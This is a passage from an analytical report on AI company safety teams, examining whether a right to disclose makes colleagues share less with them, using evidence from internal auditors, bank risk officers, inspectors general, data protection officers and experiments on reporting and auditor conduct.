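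The two surveys differ on how common the pressure is. In the worldwide survey, 29% of chief auditors said they had been directed to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding, and another 5% preferred not to answer. That 29% is little more than half the earlier survey's 54.7%, though Rittenberg says the worldwide survey corroborates the earlier one. The earlier survey's wording, "omit or modify", covers milder requests than "suppress or significantly modify", and chief auditors who had been pressured may have been more likely to answer a survey about politics. Auditors also judged for themselves which findings were valid, and Rittenberg accepts that some of what they called pressure was honest disagreement about the facts.

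Fear of embarrassment seems to explain most of it. When the researchers asked what the situation involved, at least 70% of auditors in both large and small departments described an operational audit that would reflect badly on important managers. Misuse of company money by executives and disputes over financial reporting were much less common.

Auditors in the survey also reported what had happened when they or members of their team refused to back down. The most common consequence was exclusion from meetings, reported by 33%, followed by lost opportunities (18%) and budget cuts (4%). Only 1% reported a pay cut and 1% a demotion. One chief auditor in Miller's research ignored an executive, took an issue to the board and was then excluded from key executive meetings.

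Achiam predicted this for safety staff, and it happened to people who had kept the matter inside the company. Accounting Today quotes Rittenberg as saying he could not think of anyone they interviewed who "really wanted to be whistleblowers". The chief auditors wanted the audit committee and the board to deal with the problem. So Achiam was right about how organisations treat a checker who causes trouble, but they evidently do this even when the checker has no disclosure right. If an AI company gave its safety staff such a right and product teams then stopped inviting them to meetings, the reason might be that the staff had also begun to take more problems to the board.

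The survey can't show how much a disclosure right would add. Chief auditors at American public companies already had legal protection in 2015 if they reported a securities violation to the SEC, and some of the executives who shut them out may have had that protection in mind. The auditors were also describing their own treatment, and someone can be left out of a meeting for many reasons.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

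The 2007–2008 financial crisis let researchers study whether reporting lines affect results. Banks had taken risks that looked profitable until the housing market fell, and their risk departments were supposed to have warned against them. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how American banks were organised at the end of 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

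Only 85 banks, mostly larger ones, published enough information to compare reporting lines. Their shares lost 26% on average. Aebi and colleagues compared banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive with banks that had neither reporting line. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, they estimated that shares did about 24 percentage points better when the officer reported to the board and about 28 points worse when the officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity, a measure of profit, showed the same pattern. Merely having a risk officer among the top executives made no significant difference.

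Aebi and colleagues attribute the result to a conflict between the chief executive's job and the risk officer's. The chief executive wants sales, assets and profits to grow, while the risk officer wants to limit the risks the bank takes to grow them. If the risk officer answers to the chief executive, growth tends to take priority. They therefore recommend that both officers report to the board, though they add that a powerful risk officer might reduce profits in good years.

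The estimate is based on very few banks. Of the 85, seven had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The gap between the two groups, more than 50 percentage points of share value, is too large to attribute comfortably to reporting lines. One or two unusual banks in either group could greatly affect it.

Aebi and colleagues note that before the crisis most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy. If a higher reporting line protects a bank, these banks should have done worse than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, but they did better. Perhaps a risk officer close to the chief executive gives everyone false confidence. It seems at least as likely that banks with riskier businesses were the ones that appointed such an officer.

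The results for risk committees, the groups of board members who oversee risk, suggest that how often a committee meets matters more than whether a bank has one. Banks with a risk committee had worse returns, other things being equal, but the disadvantage shrank with each meeting the committee held in 2006. Aebi and colleagues estimate that it disappeared at between six and seven meetings a year. This may be because committees that met often caught more problems, or because more careful boards held more meetings.

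Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength of the whole risk function instead of one reporting line. Their index combines several measures of the risk officer's standing and of the board committee that oversees risk. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, better profits and share returns, and lower tail risk, which is the size of the losses on a bank's worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also followed by lower tail risk and higher profits.

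### Whether the reporting line was the cause

Both studies measured the risk function before the losses, so the losses can't have caused the banks' arrangements. But a cautious board might both have its risk officer report to it directly and avoid dangerous mortgages. The bank would then have survived just as well if the risk officer had reported to someone else. Kirschenmann (2011), commenting at a conference on an early version of the work by Aebi and colleagues, asked whether banks that took a lot of risk were more or less likely to have good risk governance, and warned that the results would be biased if the adjustments did not fully capture risk-taking. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid statistical way to rule this out.

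Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out a bank's own appetite for risk as the explanation by using changes at similar banks. When a bank's peers strengthen their risk functions, the bank may follow them for reasons unrelated to that appetite, and this part of the change is better evidence of cause. The approach fails if something else, such as a market scare, makes all the peers more cautious at once.

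A change in the law offers a better test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded bank groups with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them voluntarily. Since other new rules applied to both groups, a larger fall in risk at the first group would suggest that the committee or the officer caused it. The data covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

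Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no such fall. Banks became less risky after the Act, but those that had just acquired a risk committee did not improve more than those that already had one. They found weak evidence linking risk officers to an increase in risk. A second test compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks just below it, and again the risk committee made no difference. The same test was inconclusive for risk officers because very few banks were near the $50 billion threshold, as Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) later explained.

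The Act also required the risk officer to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee, like a chief auditor with two reporting lines. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from the banks' filings whether this happened, so they tested only the effect of having a risk officer. Their result suggests that an organisation can comply with an oversight rule without becoming safer, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from a real reporting line to the board. Banks used the word "risk" an average of 170 times in their 2005 annual filings and 322 times in 2015.

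Banks that adopted these arrangements voluntarily already differed from other banks. Stulz, Tompkins and their co-authors report that many large and complex banks set up risk committees before the law required them, and that doing so did not reduce a bank's risk on average. A complex bank presumably needs such a committee more, and may use it to manage risks it has already decided to take. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a risk officer, and suggested that having the officer made managers feel licensed to take risks.

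The bank evidence as a whole only weakly supports the idea that a direct reporting line to the board prevents disasters. The evidence is somewhat stronger that banks tend to be more cautious where the risk function has real standing. Neither study of the crisis measured what bankers told their risk officers. Banks with a direct line may have done better because bankers shared more, because the risk officer passed on more, or because the board listened, and each explanation would have different implications for an AI company.

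### Safety teams in AI companies

The leading AI companies have given their boards a role in safety, but safety staff still report mostly to executives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous abilities and recommends safeguards to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who decides whether to launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and require reports from company leadership, and the board can reverse a decision.

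In internal audit terms, the board has a right to intervene, but the executives hear the findings first. The committee can demand a report, but it must first know there is something to ask about. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote to its oversight bodies only after they had lost their jobs. By then, it was too late for the most useful protection a board could offer, which is a say in the dismissal itself.

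Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Employees could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's own conduct went to the board. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also the company's chief science officer. An officer of that rank can stop a launch and will hear about most things. But internal auditors try not to audit work that they direct, and an engineer in the research organisation who reported a problem with a model to the officer would have been telling one of the people in charge of building it.

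SB 53 requires quarterly reports to directors, which add a reporting route that doesn't depend on how a company is organised. These reports can get a finding past an obstructive manager, but they may come too late when a launch is a week away.

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

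A deadline for forming a team does not settle whom the team reports to. Under Dodd-Frank, banks had almost five years to appoint risk officers, and regulators had specified a reporting line in the requirement, yet the new officers had no measurable effect on risk. The companies that signed the accord have about three months to form their teams. The teams are also due a month before the standards for controls, and a company may be reluctant to reorganise a team it has just set up.

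The standards could still set rules for reporting lines, and evidence from internal audit suggests which rules would help. If the head of safety had to report to the board, executives could still set that person's pay and write the evaluation, as many do for chief auditors who report to the board. A more effective rule would require a board committee's consent before the company dismisses the head of safety or cuts the team's budget, and would let the committee meet the head of safety without executives in the room. The same applies to outside auditors. Cowle and Rowe found that companies tend to avoid auditors who criticise their clients, so a product executive who can choose and replace the auditor will probably end up with a lenient one.

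## Rights of access on paper and in practice

A head of safety who reports to the board, and whom executives can't easily dismiss, still has to find out what is happening in the company. Colleagues volunteer some information, perhaps by mentioning an odd test result over lunch or inviting a safety tester to a planning meeting. Safety staff can get other information without waiting to be told, by reading a system's logs, searching a database, or refusing to sign off a launch until they have seen the results.

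Joshua Achiam's prediction applies only to information that people volunteer, because an engineer can't withhold a log that the safety team can already open. A company would therefore risk much less by giving its safety staff a right to disclose if they could obtain most of what they need themselves. How much less depends on whether rights of access work in practice, and several kinds of oversight staff have had such rights for years.

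### Information that nobody has to volunteer

In the sharing inequality, access raises p, the chance that someone discovers a hidden result. In the earlier example of a grave finding, p was 20%, so the penalty for hiding it had to exceed 240. If the safety team reads the logs and would find 90% of hidden results, a penalty of 54 is enough. The chance that safety staff disclose the finding is 5% in both cases, so better access can offset the caution that a right to disclose causes.

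| Source | What safety staff see without being told | How colleagues can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | Which tests ran, and their results | Run the test on a system that keeps no log, or don't run it |
| Direct database access | Records that nobody thought to mention | Discuss the matter aloud and write down only the decision |
| Required signature before launch | The evidence the sign-off calls for | Hand over a vague summary the night before |
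| Seat in the meeting | The arguments as well as the decision | Settle the question beforehand in a smaller group |

Keeping information from a safety team that has a right of access usually takes some effort. To hide a logged test, somebody has to switch off the log, refuse a request or delete a file, and a careful reader may notice the gap and ask about it. When the team relies on engineers to volunteer information, an engineer can withhold it by doing nothing, and it is hard to prove that the silence was deliberate.

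Unwritten decisions leave no gap in the records. If three managers agree in a corridor to skip a test, the safety team will notice only if a rule requires that test. A vague report is nearly as effective at keeping information from safety staff, because a statement that some weaknesses remain is true of almost any model and gives the reader nothing specific to request. Delay also works, because a result that arrives the day after a launch can't affect the decision to launch.

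A large volume of records can hide information even from people who have access to it, because they have to know where to look. A safety team with access to ten thousand test runs might need a week to find the one that matters, while the engineer who ran it could point it out in a minute. Even with good access, safety staff benefit from volunteered help, which a colleague who fears disclosure can still withhold.

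### What internal auditors can demand

Most companies give internal auditors a broader right of access than they give anyone else. The auditors' professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, issued its current Global Internal Audit Standards in January 2024, and Risk & Compliance's *The IIA Celebrates the Effective Date of the Global Internal Audit Standards* (2025) reports that they took effect on 9 January 2025. A study guide, OpenExamPrep's *2.4 Authority, Conformance, and the External Audit Distinction*, summarises the right as unrestricted access to the records, personnel and physical property relevant to any engagement (an audit or advisory project). Any condition that limits this access counts as a "scope limitation".

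Internal auditors' right of access comes from the board, which grants it in a mandate that the auditors record in their charter. The 2023 draft of the Global Internal Audit Standards made the board responsible for ensuring that auditors had unrestricted access to data, records and people, according to *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024* by the accounting firm BDO. Plante Moran (2024), another accounting firm, advises board members to ask both senior management and the chief auditor whether any restrictions on access, scope, authority or resources are hindering the auditors' work.

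An auditor who is refused records can appeal to the board, which can order the executive to hand them over. The auditor cannot compel anyone to comply, and a refusal breaches the company's charter but is usually legal, so the remedy depends on whether the board wants to know.

The right is also limited to records relevant to an engagement, so somebody has to decide to audit an area before the auditor can demand any records. An executive can therefore withhold records without refusing a request, either by keeping the subject off the audit plan or by telling the auditor to stay out of the area. Many of the chief auditors whom Miller and Rittenberg surveyed had been told to stay out of high-risk areas.

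A safety team could have the same difficulty if it got access only when a product team registered a model for review. Standing access to the training and test systems would let the safety team examine models before the product team registered them.

### Inspectors general and the meaning of "all"

US federal inspectors general have stronger rights. They audit and investigate their own agencies for fraud, abuse and other serious problems. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to "all records" and other material related to their agency's programmes. The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, describes their other powers in its opinion *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015). They can issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and hire staff. The head of the agency supervises them but generally may not stop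 an audit or investigation.

Inspectors general must also keep Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems, and Congress often publicises what it learns. An official who hands a document to an inspector general therefore has more reason to expect exposure than an engineer who talks to a safety tester with a right to disclose. If fear of disclosure largely determined what oversight staff see, inspectors general would probably see little.

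Before 2010, the Justice Department never questioned its inspector general's legal authority to see records, according to his Senate testimony, *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* (Horowitz, 2015). The inspector general's office had received some of the department's most sensitive material for reviews of the FBI spy Robert Hanssen, the September 11 attacks and the surveillance programme that followed them. Horowitz said the office had always handled this material properly.

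In 2010 and 2011, FBI lawyers concluded that the inspector general should not have access to grand jury evidence, the contents of wiretaps, or certain consumer credit records. They identified about ten more categories that might be off limits, including medical information, information about sources, and anything covered by a non-disclosure agreement. Disputes over access then affected reviews on subjects including the FBI's treatment of whistleblowers, its use of secret demands for records, and the sharing of information before the Boston Marathon bombing.

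The inspector general received the necessary records in all of these cases, but sometimes only after months of delay. Horowitz usually had to raise the matter personally with the bureau's head, the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General. For the three disputed categories, the department also required the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General to decide that the review would help them manage the department before approving access. An inspector general investigating the department's leaders would thus have needed those leaders to find the investigation useful in order to get those records.

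Congress tried to settle the matter in December 2014 with a clause in a spending law that barred the department from using its funds to deny the inspector general timely access. The FBI did not change its legal position, and the inspector general reported four failures to provide timely access under the clause, two of them in investigations of retaliation against FBI whistleblowers.

In July 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel sided partly with the FBI. It found that the laws protecting the three categories each had exceptions, which together covered most of the inspector general's work. For example, the inspector general could receive wiretap contents if they would help with duties related to law enforcement. But a routine financial audit would probably fall outside the exceptions. The office concluded that the words "all records" did not override the secrecy laws where no exception applied.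 It relied on the principles that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to lift the protection of highly sensitive private information, and that a specific rule normally prevails over a general one.

Horowitz's main objection, he told Federal News Network, was that the opinion let inspectors general ask permission to see such records but left the decision to the department's employees. The U.S. Department of Justice (2015) answered, in a statement for the same Senate hearing, that the tests were objective and that FBI staff could hand over wiretap and credit information without approval from the leadership. A prosecutor had to decide on requests for grand jury material, just as when the FBI itself wanted to see it.

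Other agencies had similar disputes. The council that represents federal inspectors general reported, in a letter attached to Horowitz's testimony, that the Commerce Department's inspector general could not complete an audit because agency lawyers feared that handing over the records might break another law. Preliminary research had found more than 1,000 laws that restrict disclosure, any of which might give an agency a similar reason to refuse.

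Congress eventually changed the rule. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (April 2016) concluded that a new spending law required the department to disregard the three secrecy laws, but only until the end of the fiscal year. The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 then made the change permanent for all inspectors general. They are now entitled to timely access to all their agency's relevant records despite any other law, unless that law expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access. A special procedure applies to grand jury material.

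A safety team with a right to see "all records" could run into the same problem. A product team might reply that a customer contract, a privacy rule, legal privilege or a security restriction prevents it from sharing a file, and it might be correct. Following the 2016 wording, the company could state in its own rules that no internal confidentiality restriction applies to the safety team unless the restriction names the team. A company can't override the law or a customer's contract this way, but it can write future contracts to allow safety reviews.

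### Why the FBI refused

The Justice Department attributed the dispute to conflicting laws. Officials who wrongly disclosed protected material could face discipline, lawsuits, contempt of court and in some cases criminal charges, while the Inspector General Act required them to hand over everything, so an official with doubts about the law had good reason to wait for advice. The department also said it knew of no occasion when the inspector general had asked for material in the three categories and not received it, which suggests that officials were not trying to hide the material permanently.

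The secrecy laws alone do not explain why the FBI began objecting in 2010. All three dated from the 1990s or earlier, and the FBI had previously given the inspector general the same kinds of records, so something other than the laws' wording must have changed. In *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, an article from the conservative Heritage Foundation, von Spakovsky and Seibler argued that the 2015 opinion let officials evade audits and investigations of possible misbehaviour. But what the opinion might permit is poor evidence of why the FBI first objected five years earlier.

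The FBI did have reasons to dislike the inspector general's attention. An earlier review had uncovered serious problems in its use of national security letters, which are secret demands for records, and the department had responded in 2007 with audits and closer supervision. The FBI may have wanted to avoid embarrassment and interference. Investigations of retaliation against its own whistleblowers could also be embarrassing.

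Fear of external disclosure is a weaker explanation for the change in 2010. The duty to keep Congress informed was much older than the dispute, so it can't by itself account for that change. The 2015 opinion noted that protected material stayed protected after the inspector general received it, and did not suggest any right to publish it in a report. The Attorney General already had a separate power to halt an investigation when necessary to prevent the disclosure of certain sensitive information, but the FBI's lawyers based their objections on the secrecy laws instead of that power.

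The immediate cause was most likely a new reading of those laws by the FBI's lawyers, which may have been both sincere and convenient. It is unclear why they adopted it then. For an AI company, the case suggests that a right of access can last for decades despite a duty to disclose and then be challenged for a different reason.

Delay probably did more damage than refusal. The department said the three disputed categories made up a very small part of what the inspector general asked for. But if a few documents in a large batch may be protected, somebody has to check the batch before releasing it, so a narrow objection can slow down a whole review.

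The volume of material was also a practical problem for both sides. In the year before the hearing, the FBI had almost a dozen people working on 118 requests from the inspector general, and it handed over nearly 400,000 pages and 136,000 emails in response. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than seven years of full-time work to read the pages alone. Nothing suggests that the FBI was trying to hide anything, since the inspector general had opened 20 audits and over 30 investigations of it that year, but an organisation that did want to hide something could hand over just as much material.

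The council's letter to Congress also explained how a right of access affects what staff volunteer. Before the 2015 opinion, it said, agency staff could be confident that they were required to share information openly with an inspector general. Horowitz warned that uncertainty about this might make witnesses less forthcoming, because the agency could later call their disclosure improper and punish them for it. Similarly, an engineer who shows a result to a safety team is following the rules if the team has a clear right to see it, but is otherwise doing the team a favour and may have to justify it to a manager.

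### A right to be involved

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which governs the use of personal data, requires public bodies and many companies to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it follows the law and acts as the contact point for the national data protection authority. The organisation must keep the officer "involved, properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing this job.

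In 2023 the authorities checked how well this works. EDPB's *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the board that brings the national authorities together, covers 17,490 responses, most of them from organisations and 2,382 from the officers. In the median country, only 22.5% of respondents said the officer was always consulted on data protection issues, and another 28% said this happened between 75% and 99% of the time. About 42% said the officer always had enough information to do the job.

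The EDPS's *Results of the Survey on the designation and position* (2024) covers 69 responses from EU institutions, which are subject to a similar law and have their own supervisor. *In the DPO's Own Words*, by Gaullier, Gilligan and colleagues, presents the results of a survey of 1,120 officers that a confederation of data protection associations ran in spring 2024.

| | EDPB, organisations | EDPB, officers | EDPS, EU institutions | Gaullier and colleagues, officers |
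|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always consulted | 28% | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Consulted less than half the time | 25% | 24% | 9% | 35% |
| Always has enough information | 55% | 40% | 42% | 36% |

Organisations gave more positive answers than officers did, particularly about whether the officer had enough information. The consultant Phil Lee, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that organisations had an obvious incentive to look good, since the authorities could open investigations based on their answers. Less than a third of those contacted responded, and organisations that neglect their officers were perhaps less likely to respond. The two groups of respondents also came largely from different countries, so the results don't compare officers' views with those of their own employers.

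The survey also did not define what counted as handling an issue, and being involved in everything could be a bad sign if the officer was doing the organisation's work and then checking it. The EDPB's press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), called the results encouraging because most officers reported being consulted in most cases. That is accurate, but it is less reassuring if the cases officers miss are the ones that matter, and the survey had no question about which cases they missed.

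Organizations don't always consult their data protection officer, even when their own rules require it. At 42 of the 69 responding EU institutions, internal procedures required staff to consult the officer on every process involving personal data, yet only 12 said they always did. Gaullier and colleagues found the same pattern, with 57% of officers covered by such a requirement and 15% always consulted.

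The data protection officer's right to be involved still depends largely on other people volunteering information. Somebody planning a new customer database has to recognise that it raises a data protection issue and then invite the officer. If nobody does, the officer may never learn about the project and so be unable to object. The right would be stronger if, for example, the company's systems blocked the creation of a database until the officer had approved the request.

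Fear of disclosure may be one reason organisations leave officers out, since officers can contact a regulator directly. In the survey by Gaullier and colleagues, 48% of officers said they would consider contacting the regulator if their organisation did not respect their independence, and 50% said they would not.

A comparison of the two countries with the most respondents does not clearly support the idea that colleagues stay silent for fear that officers will go to the authority. In Germany 51% of officers would consider doing so, compared with 41% in France. Yet 49% of the German officers said they always had enough information, more than twice the 23% in France. Slightly more French officers were consulted at least a quarter of the time, 82% compared with 78% in Germany. German officers also felt better protected by the existing law, and the two countries differ in many other ways. A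 large effect of the kind Achiam predicted should be easier to see, but these differences could easily hide a small one.

Some exclusion is deliberate. In the same survey, 24% of officers had experienced restrictions on access or communication, and 11% had been denied the chance to meet operational staff to get essential details. Half reported conflict with management or manipulation of information, but the survey grouped these together, so it doesn't show how often officers were misled.

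Lack of time may be at least as important. France's data protection authority, CNIL, published the newest survey, *Les DPO à l’heure de l’IA* (2026), which 2,390 data protection officers answered in November 2025. Of the in-house officers, 85% did the job part-time, and 60% spent a quarter of their working time or less on it. Most worked alone. Where their organisations used AI or planned to, 58% of officers were always or often involved in AI projects, and 42% rarely or never. One in five did not know what kinds of personal data the systems used.

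CNIL also divided the officers into three groups by resources and experience. Experienced officers who did the job nearly full-time were the most likely to be involved in AI projects (72%), compared with 43% of those with very little time, no team and usually no budget. One might expect the opposite if colleagues excluded officers because they feared them, since experienced officers are the most likely to find a problem and know what to do about it. However, the experienced officers also worked mainly in large organisations with more formal procedures, which could explain much of the difference.

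The EDPS (2025) has since issued new guidance for EU institutions on the position and independence of data protection officers. Guidance may clarify a right, but an officer with half a day a week for the role won't have time to use much of it. AI companies should expect the same with safety teams. A team of three that also has a launch to review that week will have little time to read test logs, even with access to all of them.

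### Lehman Brothers and Wells Fargo

Oversight staff can also have the information they need and still fail to prevent a disaster. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 deepened the financial crisis, had a risk department of roughly 450 people, with staff in each of its trading centres. The bank's executives knew its risk limits, but they exceeded some and raised others as they made larger bets on commercial property and corporate loans.

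In 2007 Lehman's executives also replaced Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, who had opposed some of the growth in risk. Her next job at the bank involved dealing with government officials, which suggests that the executives' main worry was not that she would talk to the authorities. Better access to records would not have helped her much, because the dispute was over how much risk to take in pursuit of growth, and the executives could overrule her whatever the records showed.

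Better access might have exposed a problem at Wells Fargo, a large American bank. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and the bank dismissed thousands of these employees for breaking its sales rules. In a report published in April 2017, the bank's independent directors found that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail division, had resisted scrutiny from outside it. She and the division's own risk officer had kept the number of dismissals from the board. The board learned the figure, about 5,300, only when the bank settled with the authorities in September 2016.

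The division's risk officer reported to Tolstedt, and the bank's central risk staff had little authority over her division. The central risk staff and the board therefore depended on what the division chose to tell them. The directors said Tolstedt disliked criticism and defended a sales model that had brought her success, which suggests she feared embarrassment and interference with the business. They did not say that she withheld the figure because she expected a risk officer or a board member to leak it.

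The bank had to record each dismissal to stop paying the employee. A central risk officer with direct access to the personnel database could therefore have counted the dismissals without asking Tolstedt for anything, but would first have had to think of doing so.

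## How perceived loyalty affects what oversight staff are told

A right of access can get a safety tester into a database, but colleagues still decide who sees an early draft or hears a candid remark. A right to disclose may cover every member of a safety team equally, yet an engineer will confide in one and avoid another.

Under the sharing inequality, an engineer may share a result with one tester and hide it from another, because q, the chance that sharing leads to external disclosure, is the engineer's own estimate and differs from tester to tester. In the earlier example, an engineer who faced no penalty for hiding a result shared it only when q was below 2%. Suppose the engineer puts q at 0.5% for a tester they have known for years and at 1.5% for a newcomer. If a new right to disclose adds one percentage point to both, the estimates rise to 1.5% and 2.5%, so the engineer stops sharing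 results with the newcomer but still shares them with the familiar tester.

Colleagues who call a checker loyal may mean that the checker won't take information outside the company. They may also mean that the checker will use it fairly inside, for example by hearing an engineer's explanation before writing to the engineer's manager. A checker who would never speak to a reporter can still be careless with other people's reputations, and engineers will avoid that checker too.

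Colleagues judge a tester's loyalty partly from past conduct. An engineer can mention a small flaw to a new tester and wait to see who hears about it. This is easy to do, but it reveals little about what the tester would do with a serious finding, because almost anyone can keep quiet about a small flaw. The tester's stated views help colleagues predict how they would handle a serious one. A tester who has written that staff should publish when a company ignores a danger has told colleagues what to expect if that happens.

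The flag that Joshua Achiam imagined safety staff holding up is a stated view of this kind. Staff can make or withhold such an announcement whether or not they have legal protection. His prediction may therefore be more accurate for people who advertise their willingness to disclose than for everyone a disclosure right would cover.

### An experiment on people who report lies

In *Nobody likes a rat*, Reuben and Stephenson (2012) tested whether people want to work with somebody who has reported others. In their experiment, 192 students played a game for money over nine rounds, in groups of two or three. In each round a computer gave every player a random number of points, up to 300 in a group of three. Players then stated how many points they had received and earned whatever they stated, so they could gain by lying.

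The other members of the group saw both the true and the stated figures. Any of them could report the group to a central authority, which then fined each liar three times the amount of the lie. Honest players neither gained nor lost money by reporting. With this fine, lying pays only if the chance of a report is below one in three.

After the third and sixth rounds, one member of each group of three had to leave and find a new place. For half of the players, the computer assigned these places at random. For the other half, the remaining members of each group voted on whom to admit, and a single veto kept a candidate out. Voters knew whether the candidate had reported anyone in the last three rounds, whether the authority had fined the candidate for lying, and how much the candidate had claimed on average.

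When a candidate had reported a lie, voters vetoed them 70% of the time, compared with 48% when the candidate had not. Voters who had not lied themselves followed the same pattern. Voters vetoed candidates with suspiciously high earnings, who had probably lied, only 30% of the time, compared with 67% for candidates with lower earnings.

| | Random places | Members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Players who lied in a given round | 35% | 53% |
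| Players who reported a lie when they saw one | 32% | 17% |
| Lies that led to a fine | 56% | 24% |
| Groups in which everyone always lied, rounds 4 to 9 | None | About 20% |

Lying lost money when places were assigned at random and made money when members voted, as the one-in-three threshold implies. Under voting, the players who reported most often earned the least, although the statistical evidence for this is weak.

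Reuben and Stephenson found that honest players who saw a lie were about as willing to report it under either system. They saw fewer lies under voting because the votes separated people who reported from people who lied. Similarly, strict audit offices in Cowle and Rowe's study ended up with less risky clients. A safety tester with a reputation for reporting might receive many invitations, but mostly from teams with nothing to hide. Players lied more under voting in the first three rounds, before anyone had cast a vote, so they seem to have expected reporting to become unpopular.

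Surprisingly, honest players rejected reporters, who could do them no harm. Rejection could even lower their earnings, because a group with an empty place had a maximum of 225 points instead of 300, which cut an honest player's average from 150 points to 112.5. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest people know a large enough gain might one day tempt them to be dishonest, and would rather not have a reporter in their group if that happened. They also suggest that people may dislike anyone who seems self-righteous. For either reason, an engineer with a clean record might prefer to keep a strict tester off next year's project.

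Every player had the same power to report, so voters were reacting to how a candidate had used it. This fits the suspicion that people fear colleagues who are inclined to report more than they fear the rule that allows reporting. If engineers behave the same way, a tester with a right to disclose would lose little access to information until they used that right. But the experiment never gave only some players the power to report, whereas SB 53 gives safety staff a right that other employees lack to disclose dangers that break no law.

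The players were probably harsher toward reporters than engineers would be. A lie in the game hurt nobody else in the group, so an honest player gained nothing from having a reporter there, but an engineer who is afraid of launching a dangerous model gains a good deal from a checker who will object. The voters also couldn't tell whether a candidate had reported a small lie or a large one. Amanda Askell's claim that colleagues will include a checker they consider reasonable depends on their knowing how serious the reported problems were.

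### How auditors' manner affects what managers share

Outside auditors also rely on information from the people they check, and several experiments have tested whether an auditor's behaviour changes what managers hand over. Hatfield, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *How Auditors’ Client Service Affects Managers’ Cooperation with Auditor Evidence Requests*, examined ordinary consideration, such as communicating well and limiting interruptions. In two experiments, managers who were treated better answered requests sooner and shared more evidence, including evidence against the accounting position they preferred. The American Accounting Association's summary describes the participants as more than 100 experienced finance professionals. Most of the audit leaders the researchers interviewed saw good service as a way to win business and did not connect it with getting better evidence.

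Suspicion can make people disclose less. In *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will*, Eutsler, Holderness and colleagues (2019) studied 137 people who had worked with auditors. A highly sceptical auditor caused ill will, and participants who felt ill will provided less evidence and were more inclined to recommend changing auditors. The American Accounting Association's *You Catch More Flies with Honey* describes a similar experiment in which 219 people played a manager in a dispute over the value of old stock. When the auditor was very sceptical, about 23% shared evidence that contradicted their own side. When an equally sceptical auditor also paid them a brief compliment, about 51% did. Neither apologising nor explaining that professional standards required the questions significantly reduced the ill will.

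These two studies used the same theory and tried the same remedies, so they don't independently confirm each other. MacKenzie and Agoglia's *The Power of Small Talk*, a 2025 article listed by UMass Amherst (2026), examines an even more casual influence on how defensive managers are when auditors question them. It also considers psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, which engineers who have spent a year on a model presumably feel strongly.

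In the experiment on compliments, candour more than doubled although the auditor's formal powers stayed the same. So if a right to disclose made engineers warier, safety staff might regain some of the lost candour through their own conduct. That supports Askell against the bleaker reading of Achiam, in which the right alone is enough to stop engineers from speaking openly to safety staff.

The compliment was a poor substitute for a reputation, though, because it made participants feel better about the auditor but taught them nothing about how the auditor would use the evidence. Askell said that her colleagues trusted her to be reasonable, which is a judgement about what she would do with a serious concern. Cade and Hodge's experiment came closer to this kind of trust, since managers who trusted the auditor were less bothered when the auditor had to publish details of the audit procedures.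 None of these experiments followed people who had been through a real dispute with the auditor and seen how it ended.

Even after the compliment, about half of the participants withheld the contradictory evidence, and their dispute was only about old stock. The stakes are much higher with a grave safety finding. Suppose a pleasant manner raises b, the value of talking to the safety team, from 2 to 4. If q is 5% and nobody punishes hiding, the largest loss an engineer will risk rises from 40 to 80. The engineer would still hide a finding that could lead to a loss of 1,000, unless the tester's reputation was good enough for the engineer to put q below 0.4%.

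In Eutsler and colleagues' second experiment, with 183 employees, scepticism caused less ill will among people who knew the evidence did not support their position. Hard questions evidently annoy people most when they believe they are right. A safety tester who questions every team equally hard may therefore offend the engineers with clean results, who might otherwise have mentioned something worrying about a neighbouring project.

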